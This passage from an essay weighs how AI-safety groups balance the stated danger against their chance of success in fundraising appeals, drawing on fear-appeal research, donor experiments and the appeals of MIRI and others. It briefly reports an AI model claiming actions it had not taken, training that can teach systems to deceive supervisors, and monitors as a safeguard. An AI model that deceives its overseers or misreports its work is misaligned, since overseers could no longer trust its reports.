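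Thornley thinks work on AI safety passes this test, because an ordinary reader is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He gives no figure and says only that the chance is far better than the stranger's, which is a low standard. Such connections also help someone who wants to lobby a minister more than someone who wants to send $100 to a laboratory.

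One reader replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what society should do. Thornley accepted that the argument then works, since few people doubt that a government could do something about a large danger. For an individual, he thought the step from "doom is likely" to "you can prevent it" was much too doubtful to leave unstated. The same argument can therefore be fair when made to a parliament but poor when made to a private donor, with a funder that gives $1 billion a year somewhere in between.

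In 2013, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether it was wrong to give MIRI $100 on the grounds that MIRI had a fair chance of reducing the danger and the $100 would add a tiny amount to that chance. Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with it, and the reader gave the money. He said that each dollar given to a large effort that either succeeds or fails has only a minute chance of changing the outcome, and that his rule against tiny probabilities applied to whole projects. He would call it a case of Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working and somebody used the stakes to shut down discussion.

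This is right about the arithmetic. Suppose that doubling the field's effort would remove 5% of a 70% risk, as in the earlier check on Greyfield's numbers. Doubling the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would take 185,000 gifts of $10,000, which together would raise the chance of survival by 3.5 percentage points. The first gift would add about 1 in 3.7 million and later ones less, for an average of about 1 in 5.3 million. If every donor refused because one gift adds so little, humanity would miss the whole 3.5-point gain.

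A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used similar reasoning to suggest where the lower limit might be. If the world spent $70 billion on reducing extinction risk over 20 years, it could fund ten million grants of $7,000. The money would then seem well spent if each grant had a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The commenter would be much more sceptical if each grant had a 1 in a trillion chance, because the whole $70 billion would then give a total chance of only 1 in 100,000.

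But the reader's $100 went to MIRI, and Yudkowsky's defence was strongest for the cause as a whole. Another participant in the discussion of MIRI's chances thought that all work on AI risk, over time, had a small-to-medium probability of making an astronomical difference. MIRI's own chance had to be far smaller, because it was tiny compared with governments and the AI industry, its approach might prove irrelevant, and others might do the work later. A fundraiser who argues that "the field has a fair chance" therefore needs separate reasons to claim that "we have a fair chance".

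Defenders of acting on small chances often point to insurance, but an alignment donor is in a different position. People sensibly insure against events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less, and airline pilots rehearse engine failures although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours. These examples show that a remote danger can be worth acting on. An insurer will almost certainly pay if an insured house burns down, but an alignment gift will probably do nothing, even though the danger it addresses may be quite likely.

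Voting is a closer comparison, and the wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* uses it too. In a reasonably close election with ten million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is very roughly 1 in 10 million. If the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of ten million people, that vote has an expected value of about $1,000. The answer is the same in a larger country, because the chance falls as the number of people who benefit rises. So a tiny probability doesn't by itself make an act foolish.

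The comparison with voting fails because all the gifts to alignment together may change nothing, whereas all the votes together are certain to decide the election. We also know how elections work and have seen thousands of them, so an estimate of 1 in 10 million has some basis. Greyfield's 1 in 400,000 depends on its director's guess about how much a working test would help, and that guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

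With chances this small, a donor may not know whether a gift helps. If it has a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing one, the net benefit is 1 in 2 million, and a slight change in either guess could make the gift harmful on balance. Voters can back the wrong party too, but they can usually learn more about a party than a donor can about the side effects of a research programme.

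Yudkowsky's argument therefore answers the complaint that a single gift is too small to matter. But if a donor doubts that the whole programme has a fair chance, the group still has to meet Karnofsky's demand and explain why its work would change what happens. How much the group asks for also matters. Pascal wanted people to reorganise their lives around his wager, but someone who isn't sure whether to act on small chances can reasonably give $100, or a tenth of a charity budget, without spending a career on them.

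### If the odds look hopeless

A group can also fall below the lower limit by convincing its readers that nothing will work. When Yudkowsky proposed to "die with dignity", he assumed that humanity was near the bottom of the logistic success curve. Karnofsky disagreed in 2023, arguing that we could succeed without dignity. He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of alignment stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

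His argument begins with AI systems of roughly human ability, which might be easy to align. Systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing could pick up the idea of doing what a supervisor intends, and a little more training might be enough to make them act on it. Developers could also take fairly simple precautions: AI "watchdogs" that look for signs of danger in other systems, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and training that penalises dishonesty detected inside the system. None of these methods requires a breakthrough, although any of them might fail.

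If that stage went well, safe systems could greatly outnumber dangerous ones. People could then use the safe systems to study alignment, monitor other AI projects, or produce a demonstration of danger alarming enough to make governments act.

Karnofsky considered three main objections: AI might leap far beyond human ability before anyone had safe systems to help; even human-level systems might develop ambitions of their own; and a few dangerous systems might do more damage than many safe ones could prevent. He rated each objection as plausible but less than 50% likely. But if each had an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 22%. That is consistent with his claim of better than 10%, but far from reassuring.

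One reason Karnofsky had some hope was that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, which rewards results and can teach a system to deceive its supervisors. That reason is weaker now because developers use far more reinforcement learning. Karnofsky had guessed that they would, and he still thought the outcome was open.

Karnofsky's disagreement with the pessimists affects what a group can ask donors to fund. People who think only a miracle can save us tend to want money to delay AI, or for brilliant researchers who might produce the miracle. Karnofsky thought that "every little bit" helps, including security, standards, good relations with regulators and clear public communication, so a modest project is much easier to justify on his view.

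Extra effort isn't always valuable when the outcome looks uncertain. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two situations in which you give a city bill even odds of passing. In one, the vote is open and small events could change the result. In the other, the mayor has probably already taken a firm position that most of the council will follow, but you don't know what it is. Lobbying a few members makes more sense when the vote is open. The warning from finm about problems of uncertain difficulty applies here too. A group that puts survival at 50% should therefore say whether it thinks the future is still open or merely doesn't know how it will turn out.

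### If the problem will probably be solved anyway

The optimist's case for giving goes back to 2019, when the research group AI Impacts interviewed four relatively hopeful researchers. One of them, Paul Christiano, estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Since so few people were working on the problem, he thought a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5%.

Christiano was hopeful because he thought the argument for doom could fail in any of several ways. Alignment might not be a serious problem, a little effort might be enough to cope with it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. He also argued that few things can each destroy 10% of the future's value, because otherwise none would be left. Readers weren't convinced by this. If ten disasters each destroyed 90% of the remaining value, it would fall from 100 to 10, then to 1, then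 to 0.1, without ever reaching zero.

A gain of five percentage points in the chance of survival would be enormous. If we treat Christiano's figures as survival odds, they rise from 90% to 95%, an improvement of about 1.1 bits. A pessimist who starts at 1% would need about 2.7 bits to gain the same five points. So an optimist who thinks the problem will probably be solved can still expect more from a given amount of progress than a pessimist does.

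Christiano later became more worried. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. These figures measure different things from the 10% he gave in 2019, so they don't show that his estimate doubled or quadrupled, but the 2019 figure no longer represents his view.

As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, and that ten years of funding at the 2026 level, $18.5 billion in total, would halve that chance. This would save 400 million lives on average, at about $46 each. Halving a 1% risk for the same amount would cost about $460 a life, and halving a 0.1% risk about $4,600, which is similar to common estimates for the best malaria charities. On these assumptions, a donor who cares only about people alive today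 would have a reason to give until the odds of survival reached about 99.9%.

The weak point is the assumption that the money would halve the risk. Rohin Shah, another of the four researchers, gave about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without further help from people focused on the long-term future. He expected AI developers to notice problems early and fix them, since nobody wants an AI system that works against its makers. If he was right, much of what donors pay for would have happened anyway. But his optimism depended on gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI abilities jumped suddenly, though with much less confidence. A donor who shares his view might pay for work that would help after a sudden jump, when developers would have little time to learn from their mistakes.

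The economist Robin Hanson, also among the four, thought that perhaps a hundred people should work on the problem and that everyone else should save their resources until there was a concrete design to study. That was a reason to wait in 2019, but researchers now have powerful systems to experiment on. An optimist who still wants to wait needs a different reason, such as evidence that the AI companies will pay for the necessary work themselves.

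## How people respond to messages that pair a threat with a remedy

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend something to do about it. One example is a leaflet that warns of lung cancer and urges smokers to quit. The warning corresponds to the urgency claim and the recommendation to the tractability claim, so this research gives some idea of how people might react to a letter like Greyfield's. But most of it is about people protecting their own health, which is very different from paying twelve strangers to do research.

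### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals, in 1992. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that in this model people judge the threat before the remedy. They consider how bad the danger would be (its severity) and how likely it is to affect them (their susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and the rest of the message has no effect.

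People who do feel threatened then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes two possible outcomes: danger control, in which people adopt the recommended behaviour, and fear control, in which they resist the message to feel better, perhaps by throwing the leaflet away, deciding that the author is exaggerating or getting angry at being manipulated.

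Most readers of Greyfield's letter could easily send $100, so low self-efficacy is rarely the obstacle. Low response efficacy is a much bigger one. If readers accept that people will probably lose control of AI but doubt that a test would help, the model predicts that some will manage their fear by dismissing the danger. A weak tractability claim could therefore undermine the urgency claim.

However, Witte's model treats threat and efficacy as separate judgments, so it predicts that the most persuasive message describes a terrible danger and an excellent remedy, rather than middling odds. Health campaigns can often do this honestly. Tetanus, for example, is deadly, and the vaccine works. Middling odds would be more persuasive only if readers inferred one judgment from the other. That inference is plausible for alignment, where the difficulty of the problem may affect both, but it isn't part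 of Witte's theory.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

A direct test of the model needs at least four groups of people, one for each combination of a strong or weak warning (threat) and a strong or weak case for the remedy (efficacy). Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six experiments that varied both in this way and measured what people did afterwards. Across those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

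The d in these results is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The average person in the group with the stronger message scores higher than about 62% of the other group when d is 0.31, and higher than about 76% when d is 0.71.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people and found that fear appeals worked on average, with an effect size of d = 0.29. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages that didn't. The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. If this is right, a warning without a remedy is less effective but still has some effect.

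Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that mentioned efficacy with messages that didn't, but a message can omit the remedy without making people doubt it. Smokers, for example, already know that quitting would help. In one tetanus vaccination experiment in their data, the warning had an effect of 0.59 without an efficacy message and 0.52 with one, perhaps because people didn't need to be told that the vaccine works. In a larger experiment with anti-smoking messages, the warning had no effect without efficacy information (−0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81).

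The two teams also measured different outcomes. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whatever each study had recorded, including attitudes and intentions, which are usually easier to change. The larger meta-analysis, by Tannenbaum and colleagues, mostly compared messages with and without efficacy statements across studies that differed in many other ways. Peters and colleagues avoided that problem by using experiments that varied efficacy directly, but six experiments are too few for a precise estimate.

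For an alignment appeal, the smaller meta-analysis is probably the better guide to how readers will respond if they already suspect the research is hopeless. The larger one may fit readers with no opinion about it. If an alignment appeal leaves out the remedy, few people can supply it from experience, as a smoker can when reading a health warning, so an alignment group has more reason than a health campaign to explain how its work would help.

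### What to say about the danger and the remedy

Describing the danger more vividly seems to have limited value. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level of fear with the middle one in 21 samples that had at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, which is practically nothing, although the 95% confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.24) allows for a modest effect in either direction.

Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was changed people's attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on their behaviour, while those that also stressed people's own susceptibility to the danger changed all three. Greyfield's letter makes the severity clear by mentioning humanity's survival, but the words "within ten years" may do more to make readers feel personally at risk.

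We can't tell from these results how readers would respond to a p(doom) of 30%, 70% or 99%, because the studies tested frightening descriptions rather than probabilities. There is one hint that too much fear can reduce persuasion. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) reports that studies tracking changes in each person's fear have found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion, while studies comparing different people usually find a linear one. But the curve is about how frightened someone feels, and nobody knows how that relates to a stated p(doom).

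Bigsby and Albarracín conducted a meta-analysis mainly to separate the effect of telling people that a recommended action works from the effect of telling them that they can do it. They examined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a claim that the action worked, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it worked. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. Fundraisers should therefore write more about why the research might succeed than about how easy it is to donate.

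The advantage also appeared in 19 comparisons where the experimenters varied the efficacy information themselves. Among people who received a frightening message, those also given a strong case for the remedy scored 0.79 higher than those given a weak case or none. Information about response efficacy alone worked about as well as information about both response efficacy and self-efficacy. But only one paper varied self-efficacy separately, so the finding that it doesn't matter is less secure than the finding that response efficacy does. The meta-analysis also reuses more than half of Tannenbaum and colleagues' sample, so its results are not independent of theirs.

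An honest alignment group can't promise that its remedy will work, and it may worry that admitting this will put people off. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on its own recommendation, such as by noting that condom users can still catch HIV. On average, these messages did no worse than messages that didn't address how well the recommendation works. This is mildly reassuring, but condoms are still very effective, and none of these messages described a remedy with an even chance of success, which is what Greyfield offers.

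### Paying someone else to remove the danger

People who get vaccinated protect themselves regardless of what others do. By the director's estimates, a $100 gift to Greyfield raises humanity's odds of survival by about 1 in 40 million, and donors share that benefit with people who gave nothing. They also have to trust Greyfield to do the work. So an alignment donor needs to believe both that the research would reduce the danger and that the gift would add to the research, and health experiments provide almost no evidence about the second belief.

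Weak evidence suggests that fear appeals are less effective when the danger is shared. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, messages about the environment or society had an effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. But messages about dental hygiene (0.10) and driving (0.13), which concern personal risks, did little better, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference between health and other topics. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis were about health, so neither result is conclusive.

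A 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, described in Karlan and Wood's *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2014), bears more directly on the tension between the two claims. The researchers asked people about funding clean water that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp during a cholera outbreak. People were less willing to fund it when the camp's population was larger. The remedy would have saved just as many lives, but it seemed smaller relative to the problem.

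The same thing could happen to Greyfield. A working test would lower a 70% risk to 69.9%, removing one part in 700 of it. If the risk were 10%, the same 0.1-point cut would remove one part in 100 and might sound more worthwhile, even though it would save just as many people on average. A fundraiser who noticed this would have a reason to understate the danger, as long as it still sounded serious enough to act on. Such shading could produce middling odds. But the experiment varied the number of people at risk rather than the probability of a disaster, so the effect on stated odds remains a guess.

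### Experiments on AI risk

Johanna Roniger tested messages about AI in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one covered the dangers first and then the promising work. All three explained that people might misuse very powerful AI systems or lose control of them.

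The fear article did the most to convince people that the risk was high, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article rated the risk of an AI catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and feeling hopeful reduced that support.

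These results are weak evidence that people want to hear about a remedy and that the best balance depends on what the message asks for. Roniger measured how effective people thought regulation would be but didn't vary it on its own, so people who already favoured regulation may have rated it as more effective. She used only one article for each tone, so, as a reader pointed out, some other feature of the articles could explain the differences. She also didn't ask anyone for money, and she herself urged caution because she had tested many things without firm hypotheses.

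In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared existential risk with other worries about AI. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from a pool of 18 with three on each of six themes, and asked them to pick the strongest and weakest in each set. Overall, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

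This method ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Respondents said which messages would make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but they did not have to follow through. None of the comparisons varied the strength of the remedy. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other public issues, and they used the results to argue for public campaigning.

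Part of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. This is doubtful as a general rule, because Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions about fear appeals that mention death and found no support for them. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people struggle to relate extinction by AI to their own lives, which fits better with the evidence on personal susceptibility and with the success of messages about jobs and children.

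It doesn't follow that Greyfield should send a letter about jobs. Its test wouldn't protect anyone's job, so Greyfield would be raising money for one problem and spending it on another. The ranking may also be a poor guide to existing alignment donors. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people already in AI safety are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger, and most appeals for alignment funding go to those people.

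### Changing minds and getting people to give

In other fields, messages often change people's attitudes more than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

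In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as child poverty and animal welfare. People could also direct money to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, a conversation of about seven minutes made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign and 6.1 points more likely to give the organisation 25 pence of the researchers' money.

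The second experiment compared eight strategies, two of which resemble the claims in an alignment appeal. In one, the AI presented facts about the importance and urgency of the issue. In the other, called impact efficacy, it gave evidence of how individual actions lead to measurable results. The urgency facts changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Impact efficacy increased it by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. Letting the AI combine all the techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

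Facts about urgency don't seem to be enough to get people to act. But the gap between the strategies was small, and the experiment didn't test whether urgency works better when the case for impact is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but a real correlation would have been hard to detect with only eight strategies that all raised signatures by similar amounts.

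A more useful finding for fundraisers is that the conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the cause and the actions of people who did. This matches the division in alignment funding between newcomers, who may doubt the danger, and established donors, who accepted it years ago. However, the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and none of the petitions was about alignment. The researchers also paid participants, so the AI was much harder to ignore than a fundraising letter.

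### Evidence of effectiveness in a fundraising letter

Karlan and Wood worked with Freedom from Hunger, a US charity that advises small lenders in developing countries, to study its letters to past donors. The charity sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 donors in June 2007 and October 2008.

The 2007 letter introduced Sebastiana, a widow in the Andes with nine children, who had received a $64 loan and some business training. The standard version ended with her hopes for her family. The other version replaced that ending with a paragraph about research on the charity's work in Peru. The 2008 letter told a different woman's story, and its research version reported that the programme had raised profits by 16%, or 27% in bad months. Some of these letters named Yale University as the source, which made no detectable difference.

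Overall, the evidence had almost no effect on whether people gave. About 17% of recipients donated within five months, and the research letters changed that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The letters also did not clearly change the average amount given.

The research letter affected larger and smaller donors differently, which the overall figure did not show. Its effect on the chance of giving again was close to zero for a typical donor, whose last gift had been about $24, and rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each doubling of the previous gift. On that basis, the research made someone who had last given $10 about 2 points less likely to give again, and someone who had last given $100 about 3 points more likely. The pattern was stronger among people who had given in the past year, who may have been more likely to open the letter.

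Karlan and Wood suggest that larger donors care more about results and smaller donors more about the pleasure of giving, which a paragraph about research can interrupt. But larger donors may also be richer or better educated, which could explain the difference, and the study had only neighbourhood data on income and education. When the researchers divided donors into four groups by the size of their last gift, the effect wasn't statistically significant in any single group, so the evidence is stronger for the trend across donors than for the result at any particular gift size.

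The letters also replaced the ending of an emotional story with evidence, so small donors may have been put off more by the missing ending than by the research. In an appeal to small donors, Greyfield could describe the danger and the remedy briefly and concretely, and put the technical evidence on a separate page. An appeal to larger donors should include the evidence in the letter itself.

Even so, this advice goes beyond what the findings support. A "large" donor in this experiment might have given $100, so the results can't show how a foundation would respond to a request for $2 million. Freedom from Hunger could also report higher profits from a randomised trial. Greyfield has only early results and its director's forecast, which may not persuade donors who respond well to stronger evidence.

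An outside recommendation might help a small group more than a well-known group. Karlan and Wood cite a study of Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, in which an extra star raised donations by 19.5% for relatively unknown charities but had no effect for better-known ones. Those ratings mostly measured finances and governance, so donors were responding to a sign of good management rather than proof of impact.

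None of these experiments varies both the stated danger and the stated chance of success in an appeal for donations to AI safety. That would require at least four versions of a letter, for example combining a 20% or 90% risk of catastrophe with a 10% or 50% chance that the programme succeeds. If a greater danger makes the remedy less believable, readers of the 90% letters should rate the same programme's chances lower than readers of the 20% letters do.

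Measuring the effect on gifts would take a large mailing. Suppose 17% of recipients usually give, and experimenters want to detect whether raising the stated danger changes the effect of better programme odds by two percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 11,000 letters of each of the four versions, or 44,000 in all, which is more than Karlan and Wood's two mailings combined. Few alignment groups are likely to have that many past donors. Experimenters could run a cheaper test by letting people in a paid online study give away part of a bonus, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their first experiment, but they would learn little about the large donors who provide most of the field's money.

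## Wording an appeal that states both the danger and the chance of success

No experiment has compared letters like Greyfield's, so a writer has to learn from the appeals that groups have sent. Some groups describe the danger as conditional and offer a way to avoid it. Others list what they have produced and leave out the odds, and a few say outright that nothing else a donor could fund is as good.

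### A danger with a condition attached

Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, asked donors to fund mathematical research. He told them that most top AI researchers expected software to overtake human intelligence sometime this century, and that few people were working out how to align it. If the field kept making AI more capable while neglecting alignment, he wrote, there were several reasons to expect bad outcomes. He gave no odds for those outcomes or for MIRI's success. His proposed solution was research, for which MIRI had an agenda and a team of three, with two more people about to start.

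By the end of 2024, MIRI had told supporters in an update that alignment research, its own included, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought an extinction-scale catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research.

In its first fundraiser since 2019, MIRI (2025) quoted from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. The quoted passage continues, "The default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. MIRI asked donors to fund a communications team to warn of the danger and a governance team to work out how an international halt could operate.

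In both fundraisers, MIRI predicted disaster if something happened and asked for money to stop it from happening. In 2015 the condition was that people would neglect alignment research, and in 2025 it was that anyone would build superintelligence at all. Changing the condition let MIRI be extremely pessimistic about research and still ask for something that people could in principle do.

Seeking a treaty is a legitimate way to escape the tension between the two claims. Greyfield's chances fall as alignment gets harder, because its remedy is an alignment research project. A treaty is no harder to negotiate if alignment turns out to be very difficult, and it is worth more. Its chance of success is therefore nearly independent of the danger, so a group seeking one can state a very high risk without undermining its own programme.

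David Krueger, an AI professor, used the same structure when he sought $1.5 million for a new campaign group. In *Evitable*, he wrote that most current AI safety work is "unlikely to be sufficient in worlds where alignment is hard", so the public should push for an end to the race. His wording is more careful than MIRI's in that it leaves open whether we live in such a world.

The weakness of the form is that readers may take "can yet be prevented" to mean that prevention is likely, when it means only that prevention is possible. Suppose a lasting halt has a 10% chance, and without one, superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone. Humanity's chance of survival is then 14.5%. A campaign that raised the chance of a halt to 11% would add 0.95 percentage points to the chance of survival, a huge gain, but one that raised it to 10.001% would add about 1 in 100,000. To judge what a gift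 is worth, a donor needs to know how likely a halt is and how much the campaign could raise that chance. Neither MIRI nor Krueger estimated either number.

Krueger described how the campaign might fail. It might attract little attention, or do harm by turning AI risk into a partisan issue or damaging the reputation of people who work on it. MIRI reported that policymakers had become more receptive, but said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

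### What MIRI's fundraiser raised

In December 2025, MIRI aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million coming from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would match donations up to that amount. The money would increase MIRI's reserves from $10 million to $16 million, enough for two years.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors contributed $1,802,437. With the full match, the total came to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

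The result can't show that blunt pessimism raises money, because everyone saw the same appeal and there is nothing to compare it with. The book had been a bestseller only months before the fundraiser, and its authors' interviews had received millions of views. Some of the 195 new donors may have decided to give before they read the appeal. The 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money, already knew MIRI.

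The deadline also seems to have mattered a lot. Individual donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day of the year, when the match expired. MIRI's first count came to just over $1.6 million, almost exactly what it needed to secure the whole match. Donors seem to have rallied to reach that threshold, although many charities see a rush of gifts at the end of the tax year.

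The outcome depended mainly on two donors, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor, who gave 79% of the $16.3 million that MIRI received. Moskovitz is also the field's largest private funder, and nobody knows how much the wording of a public appeal influenced him.

Comparing 2025 with 2015 doesn't help much either. The 2015 fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors without a match, so individual donors gave roughly twice as much in 2025 after inflation. But AI went from a specialist subject to one of the most discussed technologies in the world in those ten years, and falling cryptocurrency prices may have held back some of MIRI's usual supporters in 2025.

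The 2015 appeal is the better model for telling donors what more money would do. Soares set out five targets:

| Total raised | What MIRI would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue as before and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Grow to ten core researchers within a year |
| $1.5 million | Recruit leading mathematicians from around the world |
| $3 million | Strengthen its operations and hold conferences and retreats |
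| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

A donor could see that the $631,957 had put MIRI past its second target but well short of the third. One reader commented that the targets made it easier to think about the effect a gift might have. In 2025, by contrast, MIRI said it didn't yet know whether it would hire one or two communications staff or many more. MIRI didn't say in either appeal how much the extra staff would reduce the danger.

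The match was also a marginal claim, and it was true for MIRI, since each of the first 1.6 million dollars donated brought it another dollar that it would not otherwise have received. Whether the match also brought the field another dollar depends on what the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have done with the money if MIRI's donors had not given. If the fund would have given it to another safety group, the match did not add to the field's total funding.

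### Outputs instead of odds

Groups that do technical research tend to leave probabilities out of their appeals. In *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce seeks $11 million, including $2 million through Manifund, to build AI tools that examine other AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies the worst ways that advanced AI could go wrong, asked for $400,000 in December 2025 (Cook 2025, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*). FAR.AI takes gifts through a standing donation page, *Support our mission*.

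| Group | Main evidence | How it describes the danger | What it says could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | More than 25 organisations have used its tool for analysing AI agents | AI systems behave in ways that even experts can't predict | Moderate success that changes little |
| CLR | Papers on why AI models become malicious and how to prevent it | Worst cases, including catastrophic conflict between AI systems | Some of its remedies could backfire |
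| FAR.AI | Endorsements from funders and researchers | A narrowing window for making AI safe | Nothing |

None of the three gives odds of a catastrophe, and none gives odds that its own programme will succeed.

One reason to cite outputs in an appeal is that anyone can check them. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and a sceptical donor can read the report. Apart Research (2025), which runs research events for newcomers to the field, points to a paper that won an award reserved for the top 1.8% of papers accepted at a leading AI conference. Such evidence suits funders who accepted the urgency claim long ago and want to know who does good work. It also means a group doesn't have to invent a number it can't defend.

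Several things must happen before an output makes the world safer. Evaluators have to use Transluce's tool to find bad behaviour they would otherwise have missed, developers have to fix that behaviour, and the fix has to hold in more powerful systems. The 25 organisations are evidence for the start of this process. Some of them build and sell AI agents, so better tools may also improve their products.

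Transluce openly says that if it fails, it expects the usual reason to be modest success that is "not doing enough to move the needle". For example, its tools might become popular without changing how we understand AI, or fall behind as AI advances. This admission may be the most useful sentence in the appeal, because it separates what Transluce can already show from what it still has to achieve. If Transluce also estimated its chance of avoiding that kind of failure, donors would have its odds of programme success.

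CLR has evidence that is slightly closer to practical use. It led work on inoculation prompting, a simple way of steering what an AI model learns from training so that bad behaviour in one narrow task doesn't spread to other tasks. Researchers at Anthropic then found that the technique worked in their own experiments. A developer's interest in a method makes it more likely that somebody will use it on the systems that matter.

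Donors also can't learn much from a list of past outputs about what their next gift would achieve. Transluce partly addresses this by dividing up its budget: 60% to expand existing research, 15% to evaluate new models and pressing risks, 10% for governance, 10% for new lines of work and 5% for overheads. CLR names the posts it wants to fill. FAR.AI offers to discuss a gift's "counterfactual impact", meaning what would not happen without it, but only in conversation. For small gifts, FAR.AI instead claims that even a little money signals to its partners that people care about AI safety. That may be true, but a donor might reasonably ask which partner would act differently.

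FAR.AI can raise money with a vague page because most of its funding comes from institutions that do their own checking. The same page would work less well for a small group without such funders.

Lists of outputs can also take the place of explaining the danger. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that CeSIA took the page about risks off its website and now looks "a bit more institutional". He considers this a mistake. A donor who doesn't know why the work matters has no reason to prefer it to other good research.

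### A portfolio of long shots

Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and hope that one will pay for the rest. An alignment group could similarly argue that each of its projects will probably fail but that together they have a fair chance of success. Transluce, CLR and FAR.AI don't build their appeals around this argument, though traces of it are common. The 10% that Transluce allots to new lines of work would come to $1.1 million if it met its fundraising target. MIRI promised "a range of experiments" in alerting people to the danger, and its $6 million target in 2015 was a bet that a second team might succeed where the first did not.

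The argument is attractive because a group can make it without pretending that any single unproven idea will probably work. If the group runs ten projects, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

That figure depends on the projects being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is a problem these methods can solve. If it is, each project has a 50% chance of success, and otherwise all of them fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%, because all ten rely on the same assumption and mostly fail together. Alignment projects at the same group often share assumptions, such as that researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

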